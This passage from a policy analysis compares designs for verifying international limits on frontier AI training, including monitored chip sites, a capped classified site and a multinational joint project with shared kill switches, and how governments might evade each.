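| What stays exempt | Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents | The work of a fixed number of chips | AI work below the frontier |
| How a breach would show | Missing chips, unexplained work or an undeclared site | Too many chips at the gate, or a gap in the national count | A founder loses access, or frontier training turns up elsewhere |

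### Monitored chips in private hands

Scher and colleagues propose gathering almost all AI chips into monitored sites without nationalizing them. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are once the monitor had installed the necessary equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to a monitored site, but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could make this easier by buying chips outright or offering cheap electricity.

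Each government would have 120 days to register its clusters and would then update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the international body could require it to merge them further.

At declared sites, this design provides most of the benefits of consolidation. Because companies still own the chips, the monitor can also still use their filings and their competitors' complaints.

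Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the largest clusters. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. Finding the smallest could take two years, despite the 120-day deadline in the draft's main text. This order would secure most of the chips quickly, but they acknowledge that it could give states more time to hide some. Ten undeclared clusters of 900 H100-equivalents each could perform nearly 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, about 80 times the draft's limit for a training run. Even if splitting the work among ten sites wasted half the computing, the rest would be 40 times the limit.

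A government that wanted to cheat could also sabotage its own search for chips, and the authors concede that gathering chips at home may not give other countries enough assurance. But they argue that even a classified program has probably bought its chips through channels that leave records, and that intelligence and challenge inspections would add checks. In the draft, challenge inspections need approval from a council that at first includes only the United States and China, and its members must agree on any proactive decision. Unless negotiators made an exception, either country might be able to block a search of its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, which the draft is designed to support.

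Intelligence and military data centers are another weak point. The draft would give them fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring, to make governments more willing to sign. Other countries might consider this unfair, especially those with few secret data centers. A state project would make the problem worse if the government labeled all its frontier sites sensitive, so the agreement would need to limit how many sites could qualify for the lighter treatment.

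### A civilian project with a small secret part

A government committed to a state project could put nearly all its frontier training on civilian campuses that foreign inspectors can enter. A separate classified site would have a fixed maximum number of chips. Inspectors would count the chips at the gate but would not see what they were used for inside.

However, a fixed cap would get looser every year. A classified site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about 230 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the computing needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 26 days two years later. To stay equally tight, the cap would have to fall to about 560 chips by then, which no military is likely to welcome.

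Instead, the two sides could let the classified site run models but not train large ones, by giving its chips only slow connections to one another. Inspectors would have to check the wiring before the site became secret and after every major repair. The site could then keep more chips, but the armed forces would have to bring in models trained on the civilian campuses. They might accept this for planning and translation but refuse it for models that had to learn from secret data.

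The harder objection is that one government would run both parts. It could move staff and trained models from the campuses to the classified site, or build a third site that gate counts would not reveal. The monitor would still depend on chip suppliers' records, so this design is much safer when the country buys its chips abroad than when it makes them itself.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a narrower central project that would do only the main training and safety testing. It would have to share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. They propose this to limit the project's power, but it would also help a monitor. Large-scale training would happen at a few sites with one declared purpose, while companies would keep publishing information about the chips they use to serve customers. The monitor would still have to make sure nobody used those commercial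 chips for training, which could be a large job because serving customers may take more chips than training.

### A project that several governments run

Forethought's joint project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It is modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that began operating communications satellites in the 1960s. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and its members would ban frontier training anywhere else. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity.

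The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Forethought's examples of major decisions do not include access to data centers. If the treaty left it out, the United States could decide alone who enters the American half of the sites, so a founder worried about monitoring should ask to have access added to the list of major decisions.

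Every founder would also have access to kill switches for all the data centers. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. A host government that seized a data center by force might disable a kill switch before anyone used it, and could use the chips to train a new model even without the existing weights. But the seizure would be an obvious breach, and eight other governments would know about it immediately.

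China would not be a founder, and this is the biggest problem for monitoring. The proposal would reassure China, the country most likely to suspect cheating, less than it would reassure America's allies, who already share a good deal of intelligence with the United States. China might see the project as a Western alliance racing against it, especially since Forethought wants training runs three or even ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Forethought says a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but considers it less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

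It tries to reduce the problem by inviting China to join later and leaving Taiwan out of the founding group. Even if China never joined, it would also benefit from a joint project because a secret violation at a project site would have to escape the notice of nine governments, or all nine would have to agree to hide it. With an American state project, China would be relying on the word of the US government alone.

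Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, has proposed a similar US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. He would combine it with an agreement that denies advanced chips to countries whose rules for frontier AI have not passed international certification. The agreement would give countries outside the partnership a reason to accept inspection, but China's reason would weaken as its own chip factories improved.

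A joint project would not by itself reveal whether a member had a secret data center elsewhere. The founding group includes countries whose companies make lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, so members could compare some suppliers' records with the project's own count. TSMC's records of finished processor shipments would be the most useful, but the company would be outside the group unless Taiwan joined later.
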